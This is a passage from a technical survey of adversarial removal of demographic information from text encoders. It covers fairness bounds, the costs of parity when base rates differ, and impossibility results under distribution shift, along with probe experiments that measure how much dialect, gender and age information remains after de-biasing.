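Real encoders leave some group information behind, but a similar argument bounds the parity gap of any classifier that uses their output. A classifier with a parity gap can act as an attacker by guessing one group when it answers yes and the other when it answers no. If the groups are equally large and the gap is $\delta$, these guesses are right with probability $(1+\delta)/2$. So if no attacker can exceed an accuracy of $a$, no classifier can have a parity gap above $2a - 1$. If the limit on attacker accuracy is 51%, the gap can be at most 2 percentage points, and if it is 56%, at most 12. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) gives a tight bound of this kind, based on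 the lowest balanced error rate (the average of the error rates in the two groups) that any attacker can achieve.

Edwards and Storkey proved a version that needs only attackers of the same type as the classifier being protected, because the best such attacker predicts the group at least as well as the classifier does. How well the best linear attacker predicts the group therefore limits the parity gap of any linear task head, but not that of a neural network later trained on the same vectors.

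None of this guarantees equalized odds. In an appendix, Elazar and Goldberg argue that it does when the data are balanced for both sentiment and dialect. Their proof of demographic parity is sound, but parity doesn't imply equalized odds. On balanced data, it only requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to add up to the same total in each group. The earlier classifier labels 90 of 100 happy and 10 of 100 sad SAE tweets as happy, but 50 of each for AAE. The two rates add up to 100% for both dialects, yet the true positive rates differ by 40 points.

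### What the adversary's loss measures

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained one network to produce artificial images and another to distinguish them from real ones. If we replace the real and artificial images with the two groups, their calculation connects the adversary's loss to the distance between the groups.

Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the distributions of $h(x)$ in two equally large groups. For a vector $v$, the best possible adversary gives group 1 the probability $p_1(v)/(p_0(v)+p_1(v))$. Substituting this into the adversary's loss gives

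$$L_z^* = \log 2 - \text{JSD}(p_0, p_1), \qquad \text{JSD}(p_0,p_1) = \tfrac12 \text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 \text{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, m)$$

Here $m$ is the average of $p_0$ and $p_1$, and $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m)$ is the average of $\log(p(v)/m(v))$ over vectors from $p$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when the two distributions are identical and $\log 2$ when they never overlap. Raising the best adversary's loss therefore makes the two groups' distributions of representations more similar, and the loss reaches $\log 2$ only when they are identical. For the ideal sentiment encoder on the skewed tweets, the adversary's loss was 0.500, so the divergence is 0.193.

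A loss close to $\log 2$ can still allow a large parity gap. With groups of equal size, the gap $\delta$ of any classifier satisfies

$$\delta \le \sqrt{2\,(\log 2 - L_z^*)}$$

If the best adversary's loss is 0.683, only 0.01 below $\log 2$, the parity gap can be as large as 14 points. To guarantee a gap under one point, the loss has to be within 0.00005 of $\log 2$.

When one group is much smaller, the loss is even less informative. In an example from Madras and colleagues, the smaller group makes up 5% of the data, and the representation is a single bit that equals 1 for 40% of the smaller group and about 3% of the larger one. A classifier that follows the bit has a parity gap of 37 points. But an adversary that minimises the usual loss never predicts the smaller group, because only 40% of the people whose bit is 1 belong to it. Its accuracy is 95%, the same as if it ignored the representation.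 Averaging the accuracy within each group reveals the difference, because predicting the group from the bit then scores 68%.

These formulas concern the best possible adversary, and nobody can be sure of having trained it. The loss $L_z$ of any actual adversary is at least $L_z^*$, so

$$\text{JSD}(p_0, p_1) \ge \log 2 - L_z$$

If an adversary predicts dialect well from a representation, the representation must contain dialect information, but it may still contain that information when the adversary fails, because the inequality sets no upper limit on the divergence.

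An adversary may fail because it is too simple. Suppose the representation consists of two bits, which always match for AAE tweets and always differ for SAE tweets. Each bit is 0 half the time in both dialects, so the two dialects have the same average vector. A linear adversary can then do no better than assign every tweet a probability of one half, for a loss of $\log 2$, although a network with one hidden layer could identify every tweet's dialect. More generally, no linear adversary can get a loss below $\log 2$ when the two groups have the same average vector.

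Equal averages give only weak protection, even when the task head is linear. Suppose half of the AAE tweets score 1 above the decision threshold and half score 1 below it, while 90% of the SAE tweets score 0.1 above it and 10% score 0.9 below it. The average score for each dialect is at the threshold, but the classifier labels 50% of the AAE tweets happy and 90% of the SAE tweets.

The distinction matters for *FairITR*, in which Chen, Qian and Chen (2026) apply adversarial de-biasing to rules that assign people to medical treatments or marketing campaigns. They prove that at the optimum, with an unrestricted adversary, every output layer assigns treatments at the same rates in both groups. Their experiments, however, use a linear adversary. They also warn that training may not reach the optimum, and they add a penalty on the covariance between group membership and each output. Like the linear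 adversary, this penalty only equalises averages.

An adversary can also fail because the encoder keeps changing. Goodfellow and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that the adversary reaches its optimum at every step, and that training adjusts the distribution directly instead of the weights of a network. Neither assumption holds for gradient reversal. In one of Elazar and Goldberg's runs, the adversary finished at 49.0% accuracy, while a new attacker with the same architecture reached 56.0% on the same data. The architecture could evidently detect the group information, and the encoder had only learned to hide it from one particular set of weights.

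### The cost of parity when base rates differ

Hiding dialect on the skewed Moji tweets has to cost accuracy there, because 80% of the AAE tweets and only 20% of the SAE tweets are happy. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, worked out the minimum cost. Call the share of real positives in a group its base rate, $b$. If a classifier gives positive decisions to a share $r$ of the group, it must be wrong about at least $|b - r|$ of them. Under demographic parity, $r$ is the same for both groups, so their error rates satisfy

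$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \;\ge\; |b_0 - r| + |b_1 - r| \;\ge\; |b_0 - b_1|$$

For the skewed tweets, the two dialects' error rates must sum to at least 60% under any classifier that satisfies parity. The dialects are equally common, so the average error is at least 30% and accuracy is at most 70%. The two error rates need not be equal. A classifier that labels half of each dialect happy misclassifies at least 30% of both. One that labels 80% of each dialect happy could classify every AAE tweet correctly, but would misclassify at least 60% of the SAE tweets.

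If parity holds only approximately, the minimum falls by the size of the parity gap:

$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \ge |b_0 - b_1| - \text{parity gap}$$

This gives a quick check on published results. Elazar and Goldberg's standard adversary left sentiment accuracy at 76.8% on the 80/20 data. If they measured accuracy on tweets with the same skew, which seems likely, the two groups' error rates summed to about 46%. In that case, the parity gap on that data was at least 13.6 points, however poorly the adversary predicted group membership.

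On the balanced Moji test set, both base rates are 50%, so the bound is zero and parity need not reduce accuracy. Accuracy there can even rise, because dialect predicts sentiment only in the training data. The table compares three made-up classifiers, with all values in percent. The ordinary classifier uses the counts from the earlier worked example.

| Classifier | TPR, AAE / SAE | FPR, AAE / SAE | Parity gap, skewed data | Accuracy, skewed data | Accuracy, balanced data |
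|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 / 58 | 55 / 7 | 66 | 83.5 | 71.5 |
| Parity on the skewed data | 60 / 90 | 10 / 40 | 0 | 66 | 75 |
| Equalized odds | 75 / 75 | 25 / 25 | 30 | 75 | 75 |

A classifier with exact parity is 17.5 points less accurate than the ordinary classifier on the skewed tweets but 3.5 points more accurate on the balanced ones. A developer who evaluates only on skewed data would see a large drop in accuracy and miss the gain for a user with a balanced population.

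The classifier with exact parity has a TPR gap of 30 points in favour of SAE, nearly as large as the gap it replaced. Any other useful classifier with exact parity on the skewed data would also have unequal error rates. If a classifier has the same true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$ for both dialects, it labels $0.8t + 0.2f$ of the skewed AAE tweets happy and $0.2t + 0.8f$ of the SAE ones. These shares are equal only if $t = f$, which means that the classifier is guessing. A standard adversary that fully succeeded on the skewed data would therefore leave a useful classifier in violation of equalized odds.

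Removing only some of the group information may leave a smaller TPR gap than removing all of it. If increasing $\lambda$ moves the classifier gradually from the first row of the table to the second, the TPR gap passes through zero in between. This may be why the standard adversary closed most of the TPR gap on Moji in Han and colleagues' comparison, although it aims at parity rather than equal TPRs.

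Zhao and Gordon's bound doesn't apply to the label-conditioned adversary, because that adversary targets equalized odds, which a perfect classifier satisfies. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) avoids the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in the same way.

How much accuracy is lost by enforcing parity in practice also depends on how hard the task is. Zhao and Gordon trained an adversary on the census data, where 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earn more than $50,000. Exact parity requires the error rates for men and women to sum to at least 19.7%, but the ordinary classifier's already summed to 27.5%, because the census features don't fully determine income. With an adversary weight of 5, the parity gap fell from 18.9 points to 3.2, and the overall error only rose from 15.7% to 16.6%. With the highest weight, 50, the gap was still 2.8 points, and the error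 rose to 20.1%. The bound explains little of this pattern, in which raising the weight from 5 to 50 added 3.5 points of error but narrowed the gap by only 0.4 points.

Zhao and Gordon also give a positive result. The difference between the groups' error rates is at most the sum of three quantities: the noise in the labels, the distance between the groups' representations, and the disagreement between the best decision rules for each group. An adversary can reduce only the distance. On the census data, the difference in error rates was 11.5 points without an adversary and between 10.6 and 11.6 points with one, so noise and disagreement probably accounted for most of the difference.

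### New populations and new tasks

Whether an encoder's output is independent of group membership depends on the texts as well as the encoder. An encoder that hides dialect in tweets from 2013 may reveal it in product reviews. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no useful encoder can hide group membership in every possible population.

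The first claim concerns demographic parity. If any set of people is divided into an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group D, then for any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same answer, there is some population of these people in which the classifier violates parity as badly as possible.

The proof uses a person in A and a person in D who receive different answers. Such a pair must exist because the classifier gives some people a yes and others a no. If everyone in A gets the same answer, someone in D must get the other one. If people in A get both answers, anyone in D can be paired with someone in A who gets the opposite one. In a population where half the people are like the first person and half are like the second, everyone in one group gets a yes and everyone in the other gets a no, so the parity gap is 100 points.

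Any non-constant representation allows some classifier of this kind, so no such representation can guarantee parity for all populations. This does not contradict the independence argument. As Lechner and colleagues point out, papers with positive results almost always let the designer of the representation see the distribution later used to measure fairness.

One of their illustrations is misleading, however. They describe a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants, as though the new ratio could break parity. It can't on its own, because parity compares rates within each group. For parity to break, the mix of people within a group has to change.

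A population of two kinds of people is also far from anything a developer would meet, but much milder changes can create a gap. Suppose a classifier has true positive rates of 0.9 on sport and 0.5 on politics for group A, and 0.7 on both for group D. If a share $w$ of each group's positive texts is about sport, the TPR gap is

$$0.9w + 0.5(1-w) - 0.7 = 0.4w - 0.2$$

| Share of sport / politics | TPR, group A | TPR, group D | Gap |
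|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 16 points |
| 10 / 90 | 0.54 | 0.70 | −16 points |

The classifier treats each text exactly as before. On the evenly mixed data, group A's advantage on sport cancelled its disadvantage on politics, so neither appeared in the overall TPR gap. Training a separate adversary for each topic would help if the developer knew which topics mattered. But even if TPRs are equal within every topic, an overall gap can remain when the groups write about the topics in different proportions. For example, if the TPR is 0.9 on sport and 0.5 on politics for both groups, a 90/10 mix of sport and politics in group A and a 10/90 mix in group D produce an overall gap of 32 percentage points.

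Lechner and colleagues prove a similar result for equalized odds. If the correct labels stay fixed and only the mix of people changes, a perfect classifier stays fair, but any classifier that makes some mistakes can become badly unfair, apart from trivial cases such as one that is always wrong.

Their main theorem asks what a representation can do for two tasks at once. Suppose the tasks concern the same population, have different correct labels, and at least one of them has different base rates in the two groups. Then no representation can meet all of these conditions:

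- Every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds for the first task.
- Every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds for the second task.
- It allows a perfect classifier for each task.

To see why, suppose one task is to detect happy tweets and the other is to detect tweets that mention another user. If both perfect classifiers are possible, the representation must contain both labels. Somebody could then use the mention detector as a sentiment classifier. If 60% of the happy AAE tweets mention someone, compared with 40% of the happy SAE tweets, that misuse has a TPR gap of 20 points. Equalized odds would survive this swap, and the reverse swap, only if each task had equal base rates in the two groups. (The proof overlooks one exception, which is when one task is the exact opposite of the other, such as detecting happy tweets and detecting sad ones. Swapping the classifiers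 then gives every answer wrong in both groups, which is useless but satisfies equalized odds.)

The theorem matters less if developers are cooperative. It rules out a guarantee that covers every classifier, including one chosen in order to discriminate. A developer who wants accurate sentiment labels would have no reason to use a mention detector, and the perfect sentiment classifier in this example satisfies equalized odds. But such a guarantee is the main reason to de-bias a representation and hand it to others, as Madras and colleagues proposed.

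### Bounds for limited shifts

These impossibility results consider the worst conceivable population, but real populations usually differ from the training data in limited ways. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) studied how much fairness a given classifier can lose when the shift has a known limit, and worked out the answer for two common kinds of shift. Schumann and colleagues had earlier measured shift by how well a classifier separates source data from target data, and Leteno and colleagues give a cross-domain bound for cases where the protected labels are inferred.

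In a label shift, base rates change, but positive texts from each group still look like the old positive texts, and negative texts like the old negative ones. Equalized odds then survives intact. The true positive rate depends only on what the positive texts in a group look like, and the false positive rate only on the negative ones. Demographic parity can deteriorate. The positive rate in a group is $\text{FPR} + b\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$, so if the base rate of group $g$ changes by at most $B_g$,

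$$\text{gap}_{\text{target}} \le \text{gap}_{\text{source}} + \sum_g B_g\, |\text{TPR}_g - \text{FPR}_g|$$

The change from Moji's training data to its test data is close to a pure label shift, since only the proportions of the four combinations of dialect and sentiment differ. Each dialect's base rate moves by 0.3. The made-up classifier with exact parity on the skewed tweets has a difference of 0.5 between its true and false positive rates for each dialect, so its parity gap on the balanced tweets is at most $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. It labels 35% of the balanced AAE tweets happy and 65% of the SAE ones, so the actual gap is also 0.3. The gap reaches the bound because the base rates move in opposite directions; if both rose together, much of the change would cancel.

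The formula also shows that more accurate classifiers are more exposed to label shift. A random classifier has equal true and false positive rates, so a label shift doesn't affect its parity gap. Chen and colleagues describe this as a direct trade-off between accuracy and the guarantee.

In a covariate shift, the texts change, but a given text from a given group still has the same chance of being positive. Let $\omega_g(x)$ be how many times more common a text $x$ is in the target than in the source, within group $g$, and let $\beta_g$ be the group's positive rate on the source. Then

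$$\text{gap}_{\text{target}} \le \text{gap}_{\text{source}} + \sum_g \sqrt{\beta_g(1-\beta_g)\,\text{Var}[\omega_g(x)]}$$

The variance is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as some texts become much more common and others much rarer. This bound can be very loose. Suppose the figures in the sport and politics example are positive rates instead of true positive rates. Moving from an even mix to 90/10 makes sport texts 1.8 times as common and politics texts 0.2 times as common, which gives a variance of 0.64. With a positive rate of 0.7 in both groups, the bound allows a parity gap of 73 points, but the real gap is 16. The bound is loose here because it has to hold for the worst classifier with these positive rates, while the classifier in the example makes decisions for group D that don't depend on topic.

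Chen and colleagues compared both bounds with real changes in 1.6 million US census records, using classifiers that predict income, with sex as the protected attribute. Changes within a state between 2014 and 2018 were closer to a label shift, and differences between states were closer to a covariate shift. Over time, the label-shift bound overestimated the change in the parity gap but had the right order of magnitude. Between states, the covariate-shift bound on parity was useful only for some decision thresholds. The bound is likely to be looser still for text, because a tweet can vary in far more ways than a census record with ten features.

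A newer approach doesn't require the developer to choose between these two kinds of shift. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) consider every distribution within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the data. In its simplest form, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. Their method computes the largest fairness gap among these distributions and allows for the error from using a finite sample. That allowance matters because measured fairness can be unstable even without a shift. When they repeatedly drew 1,000 people from the same dataset, the measured fairness of a fixed classifier varied widely.

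Their guarantee covers only shifts that keep the proportions of the four combinations of group and label the same, because it treats any change to a person's group or label as an infinite distance. It can cover a change in topics or wording, but not the label shift between Moji's training and test data. A useful distance limit may also be hard to choose. Going from an even mix of politics and sport to 90% sport means moving 40% of the texts from politics to sport. A limit large enough to allow this also allows many small moves across the decision boundary, each of which changes a decision. The certified gap can therefore be much larger than the gap the new topic mix would produce.

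*Learning Fair and Transferable Representations* (Oneto, Donini and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee for new tasks that covers the average case instead of the worst case. It assumes that past and future tasks are drawn at random from the same source, and it trains one linear representation on $T$ tasks while making the groups' average vectors equal. The average violation on future tasks can then exceed the violation on the training tasks only by an amount that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. But the constants are large. With 300 input features and 95% confidence, the bound is too loose to rule out even the largest possible violation until there are about 400 training tasks. The theory is probably pessimistic, since the paper reports good results on three real datasets. However, equal averages are a weaker condition than parity.

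Each of these bounds requires some knowledge of the target, in addition to the classifier's results on the source:

| Assumption | Criterion covered | What one must know about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Equalized odds (unchanged) and parity | For parity, how far each group's base rate can move |
| Covariate shift | Parity | For each group, how much more or less common each kind of text becomes |
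| Limited Wasserstein distance | Parity or equalized odds | How far texts can move, with group and label proportions fixed |
| Tasks from a common source | Equal group averages | That the new task comes from the same source as the old ones |

A developer can rarely confirm the assumptions from unlabelled texts. Checking for a label shift, for example, requires target texts with both sentiment and dialect labels, but a large enough sample of those would let the developer measure the classifier's TPR gap directly. Demographic parity is easier to measure because it requires only group labels. The bounds are therefore most useful when no such sample exists but outside knowledge limits how large the shift could be, as when official statistics give the range of base rates across regions. They are also useful when a developer wants to know how far conditions could change before the classifier needs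 another test.

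## Attacker experiments: how much group information remains

A representation may still contain a lot of dialect information even when the adversary fails to predict dialect from it. Training an attacker on the finished representations gives a lower bound on how much remains, since a better attacker might find more.

### Leakage after adversarial training

Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers for four pairs of task and protected attribute. They balanced the data for both labels, so guessing was right 50% of the time. The attackers had the same architecture as the adversaries and trained on the same tweets. This makes the attack harder, because the encoder learned to hide the attribute in those tweets. The table gives accuracies in percent.

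| Task | Protected attribute | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Dialect | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 / 64.7 |
| Mention | Dialect | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 / 81.5 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 / 75.6 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 / 72.5 |

Adversarial training removed about 60% of the attacker's advantage over chance for dialect in the sentiment classifier and about 40% in the mention classifier, but only 16% for gender and 22% for age. The adversaries' own accuracy finished between 49% and 54%, so a developer who looked only at that would have thought the attributes were nearly or completely gone. With 10,000 development tweets, the margin of error on each accuracy is about one point, too small to explain the remaining leakage. The reductions for gender and age are small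 enough that another training run might have given different results.

Leakage was higher on new data. On 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training, the attacker predicted dialect with 59.7% accuracy in the sentiment setting. Leakage was also higher when the training data had an 80/20 skew, although adversarial training reduced it from 73.5% to 60.6%. Elazar and Goldberg tried several ways of strengthening the adversary, but none reduced leakage to chance.

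Information about the attribute remained even in tweets that the adversary had trained on. Attackers trained on 90% of those tweets and tested on the other 10% were right between 58.1% and 64.3% of the time. This counts against one possible explanation, that the encoder overfits and removes the attribute from the training tweets only.

They also looked for the part of the encoder responsible. An LSTM encoder has a table of word vectors and a recurrent network that combines them. They took an ordinary encoder and a de-biased one, swapped these parts, and trained new attackers:

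| | Ordinary word vectors | De-biased word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent network | 64.5 | 67.8 |
| De-biased recurrent network | 59.3 | 54.8 |

Most of the leakage came from the recurrent network, and replacing only the word vectors did not reduce it. The hybrid encoders combine parts that were never trained together, but new task heads on them predicted sentiment almost as well as heads on the original encoders, so the comparison seems fair.

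Rare words explain some of what remained. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment with ten random seeds and trained an attacker on each encoder. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 development tweets and were right about 776 of them, or 82%. Some of the tweets contained telling words such as "Bestfrand" or constructions such as "Going over Bae house". Words in the consistently classified tweets were significantly rarer in the training data than words in tweets on which the attackers split evenly. The adversary has few chances to change a rare word's vector, so the vector can stay associated with one dialect. Attackers with an average accuracy of 56% can therefore still predict the dialect of a minority of tweets much more accurately.

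### Whether the cues hold in other texts

An attacker might rely on patterns peculiar to one collection of tweets. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) tested this for gender and age in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They trained attackers on PAN16 representations as before, then applied them unchanged to other texts. All the test sets had equal numbers in each group.

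| Test data | Age, ordinary encoder | Age, de-biased | Gender, ordinary encoder | Gender, de-biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN16, new authors | 67.9 | 53.5 | 56.8 | 53.7 |
| 100 other Twitter authors | – | – | 50.9 | 52.6 |
| Another Twitter collection | – | – | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| Blogs | 50.6 | 55.1 | 50.9 | 50.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 49.3 |
| Other social media | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 48.3 |

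Outside PAN16, nearly all the attackers' accuracies are close to 50%. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had learned correlations limited to one sample, which would not bias the classifier's decisions on new data.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, with a small qualification. The attackers stayed above chance on PAN16 authors they had not trained on, so the cues came from the collection as a whole, perhaps from its topics or how its users were chosen, and not from particular authors.

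The second half doesn't follow. Suppose women in a set of blogs write more often about family, and the encoder represents this topic, but the topic had nothing to do with gender in PAN16. An attacker trained on PAN16 would give family words no weight and score 50% on the blogs. The task head might still use those words because they help to predict mentions, and it would then treat men's and women's blogs differently. Only an attacker trained on labelled blogs could show whether the blogs' representations contain gender information, and Barrett and colleagues didn't train one. Comparing the classifier's error rates on men's and women's blogs would show more directly whether its decisions differ by gender.

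The attackers' low accuracy on new domains is also no evidence that adversarial training works, because attackers on the ordinary encoder failed there too. These experiments also leave out dialect, the attribute that leaked most. A spelling such as "iont" probably indicates the same dialect in other informal writing, whereas gender and age have no comparable markers in these data. Twenty-eight people could not reliably tell whether a man or a woman had written the tweets that the attackers had classified most confidently by gender.

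The exception in the table is age on blogs, where the attacker did better after adversarial training (55.1%) than before (50.6%). With 8,000 blog sentences, 55.1% would be about nine standard errors above chance if the sentences were independent. Sentences by the same blogger are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. The same problem affects the Twitter results, because just 100 authors wrote 49,600 of the test sentences. An accuracy of 52.6% would be eleven standard errors above chance if those sentences were independent, but a few authors who happen to be easy to classify could produce it.

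If the blog result is real, the adversary may have removed the strongest cues in PAN16 and left the attacker with weaker ones that hold more widely. This fits the paper's finding that a few phrases dominated the attackers' predictions before adversarial training and none did afterwards. But the blog result is one of eight for de-biased encoders on new collections, and nobody has shown that it recurs across training runs.

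### Leakage from larger encoders

Attackers can recover more group information from pretrained encoders. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT for sentiment on the dialect tweets and found that an attacker could predict dialect from it with 81.2% accuracy, compared with 64.5% from Elazar and Goldberg's LSTM.

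Their method, Adversarial Scrubber, adds a two-layer network after BERT and attaches the adversary to its output. It trains the encoder and the added layers to make the adversary's predicted probabilities as even as possible, instead of reversing the adversary's gradient. They also tried a second penalty, on the probability given to the correct group. With two groups this backfired, because the adversary predicted the opposite group and a new probe could recover the group information.

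They measured leakage in two ways. One was the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The other was description length, which also takes into account how many examples the probe needs. Imagine sending the dialect labels to somebody who already has the vectors. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a confident correct prediction costs little, an even guess costs one bit, and a confident mistake costs a lot. The probe first trains on a tiny share of the data and encodes the labels in the next block, then trains on both blocks and encodes the one after. With $K$ groups and blocks that end at example $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total is

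$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i\big(z_{t_i+1}, \dots, z_{t_{i+1}} \mid h(x)\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. If two representations both let a probe reach 60% accuracy, but one requires 500 examples and the other 100,000, the first has the shorter description. A longer description therefore suggests that the attribute is harder to extract.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues ran tests on eight datasets, one of which has two protected attributes. The first five contain dialogue or similar text, and their protected attribute is the gender of the person being discussed.

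| Dataset and attribute | F1, fine-tuned BERT | F1, after Scrubber | Length, fine-tuned BERT | Length, after Scrubber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funpedia, gender (3 groups) | 51.0 | 29.8 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Wizard, gender | 67.4 | 54.7 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| ConvAI2, gender | 72.8 | 56.0 | 109.0 | 133.5 |
| LIGHT, gender | 75.3 | 52.8 | 55.9 | 74.7 |
| OpenSub, gender | 70.2 | 40.7 | 311.9 | 373.7 |
| Biographies, gender | 62.3 | 57.1 | 448.9 | 449.5 |
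| DIAL, dialect | 81.7 | 58.2 | 176.2 | 290.6 |
| PAN16, gender | 68.6 | 48.6 | 267.6 | 313.9 |
| PAN16, age | 59.0 | 50.5 | 295.4 | 315.1 |

Random guessing gives an F1 of 33.3 with three groups and 50 with two. Leakage fell on every dataset and came close to chance on several, with little loss on the main task in most of them. Dialect was again the hardest attribute to hide in the tweets, with an F1 of 58.2. Using two adversaries at once on a subset of PAN16 reduced F1 from 66.5 to 53.8 for age and from 69.3 to 54.4 for gender, without making the mention classifier worse.

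The results on the biographies need more caution. Ordinary fine-tuning had already reduced the probes' F1 for gender from 99.2 to 62.3, and the Scrubber hardly changed the description length. The same probes predicted occupation with an F1 of 99.9, whereas the ordinary classifier in Han and colleagues' comparison was 81.5% accurate. The biographies may still have named the occupation, which would make it easy for the encoder to discard everything else.

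Description length has its own weakness, because a long description can come from an overconfident probe as well as from a clean representation. A code that ignores the vectors uses one bit for each of the 166,000 training tweets in DIAL. The reported lengths appear to be in thousands of bits. If so, 290.6 is much longer than that code, and the probe must have made many confident mistakes.

Stronger attackers recover more group information. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested Adversarial Scrubber and other methods on fine-tuned BERT with several nonlinear attackers and reported the result of the most accurate one. Even against the best of the earlier methods, that attacker scored 12 to 14 points above chance on the two dialect tasks and the biographies. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had reported 8.2 points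 for the Scrubber on dialect and sentiment, using one kind of probe with default settings.

The classifier probably doesn't need this leftover information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) replaced the adversary with a direct penalty on statistical dependence between the vector and the group. On frozen vectors from the DeepSeek-7B model, attackers could then predict gender in the biographies with only about 57% accuracy, while occupation accuracy was still 76%.

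Larger models do not always leak more group information than BERT. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026), probes predicted attributes of question-and-answer site users from representations of their self-descriptions. On Stack Overflow, accuracy for gender was 74.2% with BERT, 74.1% with Llama-3.1-8B and 73.2% with Mistral-7B. For location, it was 51.0%, 60.6% and 58.0%, respectively. No adversary was used on these representations, so the figures show only how much group information there is to remove.

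In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested gradient reversal on a clinical summarisation model rather than a classifier. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise hospital stays, with an adversary that predicted the patient's recorded race from the vector for the prompt's last token. The five racial groups were equally large, so chance accuracy was 20%. After 1,200 training steps, a linear attacker reached 20.3% and a nonlinear one 20.6%, and both margins of error included chance.

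The last token's vector held little group information to begin with, so the apparently complete removal is less impressive than it looks. Attackers reached only 23.0% and 21.9% on that vector when the model was trained without the adversarial gradient. The average of the vectors for all the prompt's tokens leaked much more, and adversarial training on the last token's vector did not protect it. Attackers still reached between 27% and 33% on the average. When Liu and colleagues trained against an adversary that read the average itself, a linear attacker still reached 30.8% on the best version they found. The result on the last token was also fragile. After 2,000 steps the nonlinear attacker was back at 22.8%, though the margins of error overlap slightly.

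With Adversarial Scrubber, the amount of group information that remains also depends on where the adversary is attached. On DIAL, a probe scored an F1 of 58.2 on the vector that the adversary had received, but 69.7 on BERT's output two layers earlier. A developer who saves or shares the earlier vector gets much less protection.

### Probes that rely on the task label

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that a probe may predict a protected attribute from task features that correlate with it. An attacker's above-chance accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the attribute itself is still in the representation, though it is usually taken as proof. The problem is most obvious with skewed data such as the Moji training tweets, where sentiment alone predicts dialect with 80% accuracy.

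They also prove a more surprising result, that a probe may use task features even when they add nothing to its accuracy. Suppose each vector has two coordinates, the first for dialect and the second for sentiment:

| Tweet | Dialect coordinate | Sentiment coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| AAE, happy | 1 | 1 |
| AAE, sad | 3 | −1 |
| SAE, sad | −1 | −1 |
| SAE, happy | −3 | 1 |

The sign of the first coordinate gives the dialect perfectly, and the tweets nearest to that boundary are at a distance of 1. A probe that adds the two coordinates also classifies every tweet correctly, and all four tweets are $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, from its boundary. Many training methods tend to find the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, so they favor this second probe, which gives sentiment as much weight as dialect. If such a probe is the adversary, its reversed gradient pushes the encoder to weaken the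 sentiment information too.

A related theorem shows that, under certain conditions, an encoder can keep some information about the protected attribute, leave the adversary exactly as inaccurate as an encoder that keeps none, and separate the task labels by a wider margin. Training then favors the encoder that keeps the information. The proof assumes linear layers on top of fixed features that are already neatly divided into task features and attribute features, which no real encoder provides.

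Kumar and colleagues therefore ran experiments with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, without these assumptions. They measured how far the classifier's decisions depend on the attribute, using texts that go against the usual pairing, such as sad AAE tweets and happy SAE tweets in the skewed data. Their spuriousness score compares the classifier $f$ on these texts with a clean classifier, which they train on texts from one group only so that it can't learn the correlation:

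$$\psi(f) = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{Acc}_f(\text{minority})}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}(\text{minority})}\right|$$

If the clean classifier gets 70% of these texts right and the other gets 56%, the score is 0.2. Adversarial training did not significantly reduce the score on the dialect tweets or on PAN16 with gender. On a contradiction-detection task, where negation words stood in for the protected attribute, the score fell but stayed well above zero. Adversarial training applied to a clean classifier for that task made the classifier start using negation words.

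These results are less encouraging than those of Han and colleagues, whose standard adversary closed most of the gap in true positive rate between dialects. The two papers used different encoders, measures and ways of choosing $\lambda$, so it is hard to say which of these differences matters.

Elazar and Goldberg's attackers used balanced data, so they could not have reached 56% without information about dialect, even if they gave sentiment some weight. However, Kumar and colleagues' objection that the task head may not use this information does apply.

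Comparing an attacker with the task label can also hide group information, because the attacker can predict the group less well than the label does even when the vectors contain information that the label lacks. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a linear method, rather than an adversary, to remove information about chest tubes from vectors of chest X-rays. An attacker then predicted the tube less well than the patient's diagnosis alone would have, but an attacker could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

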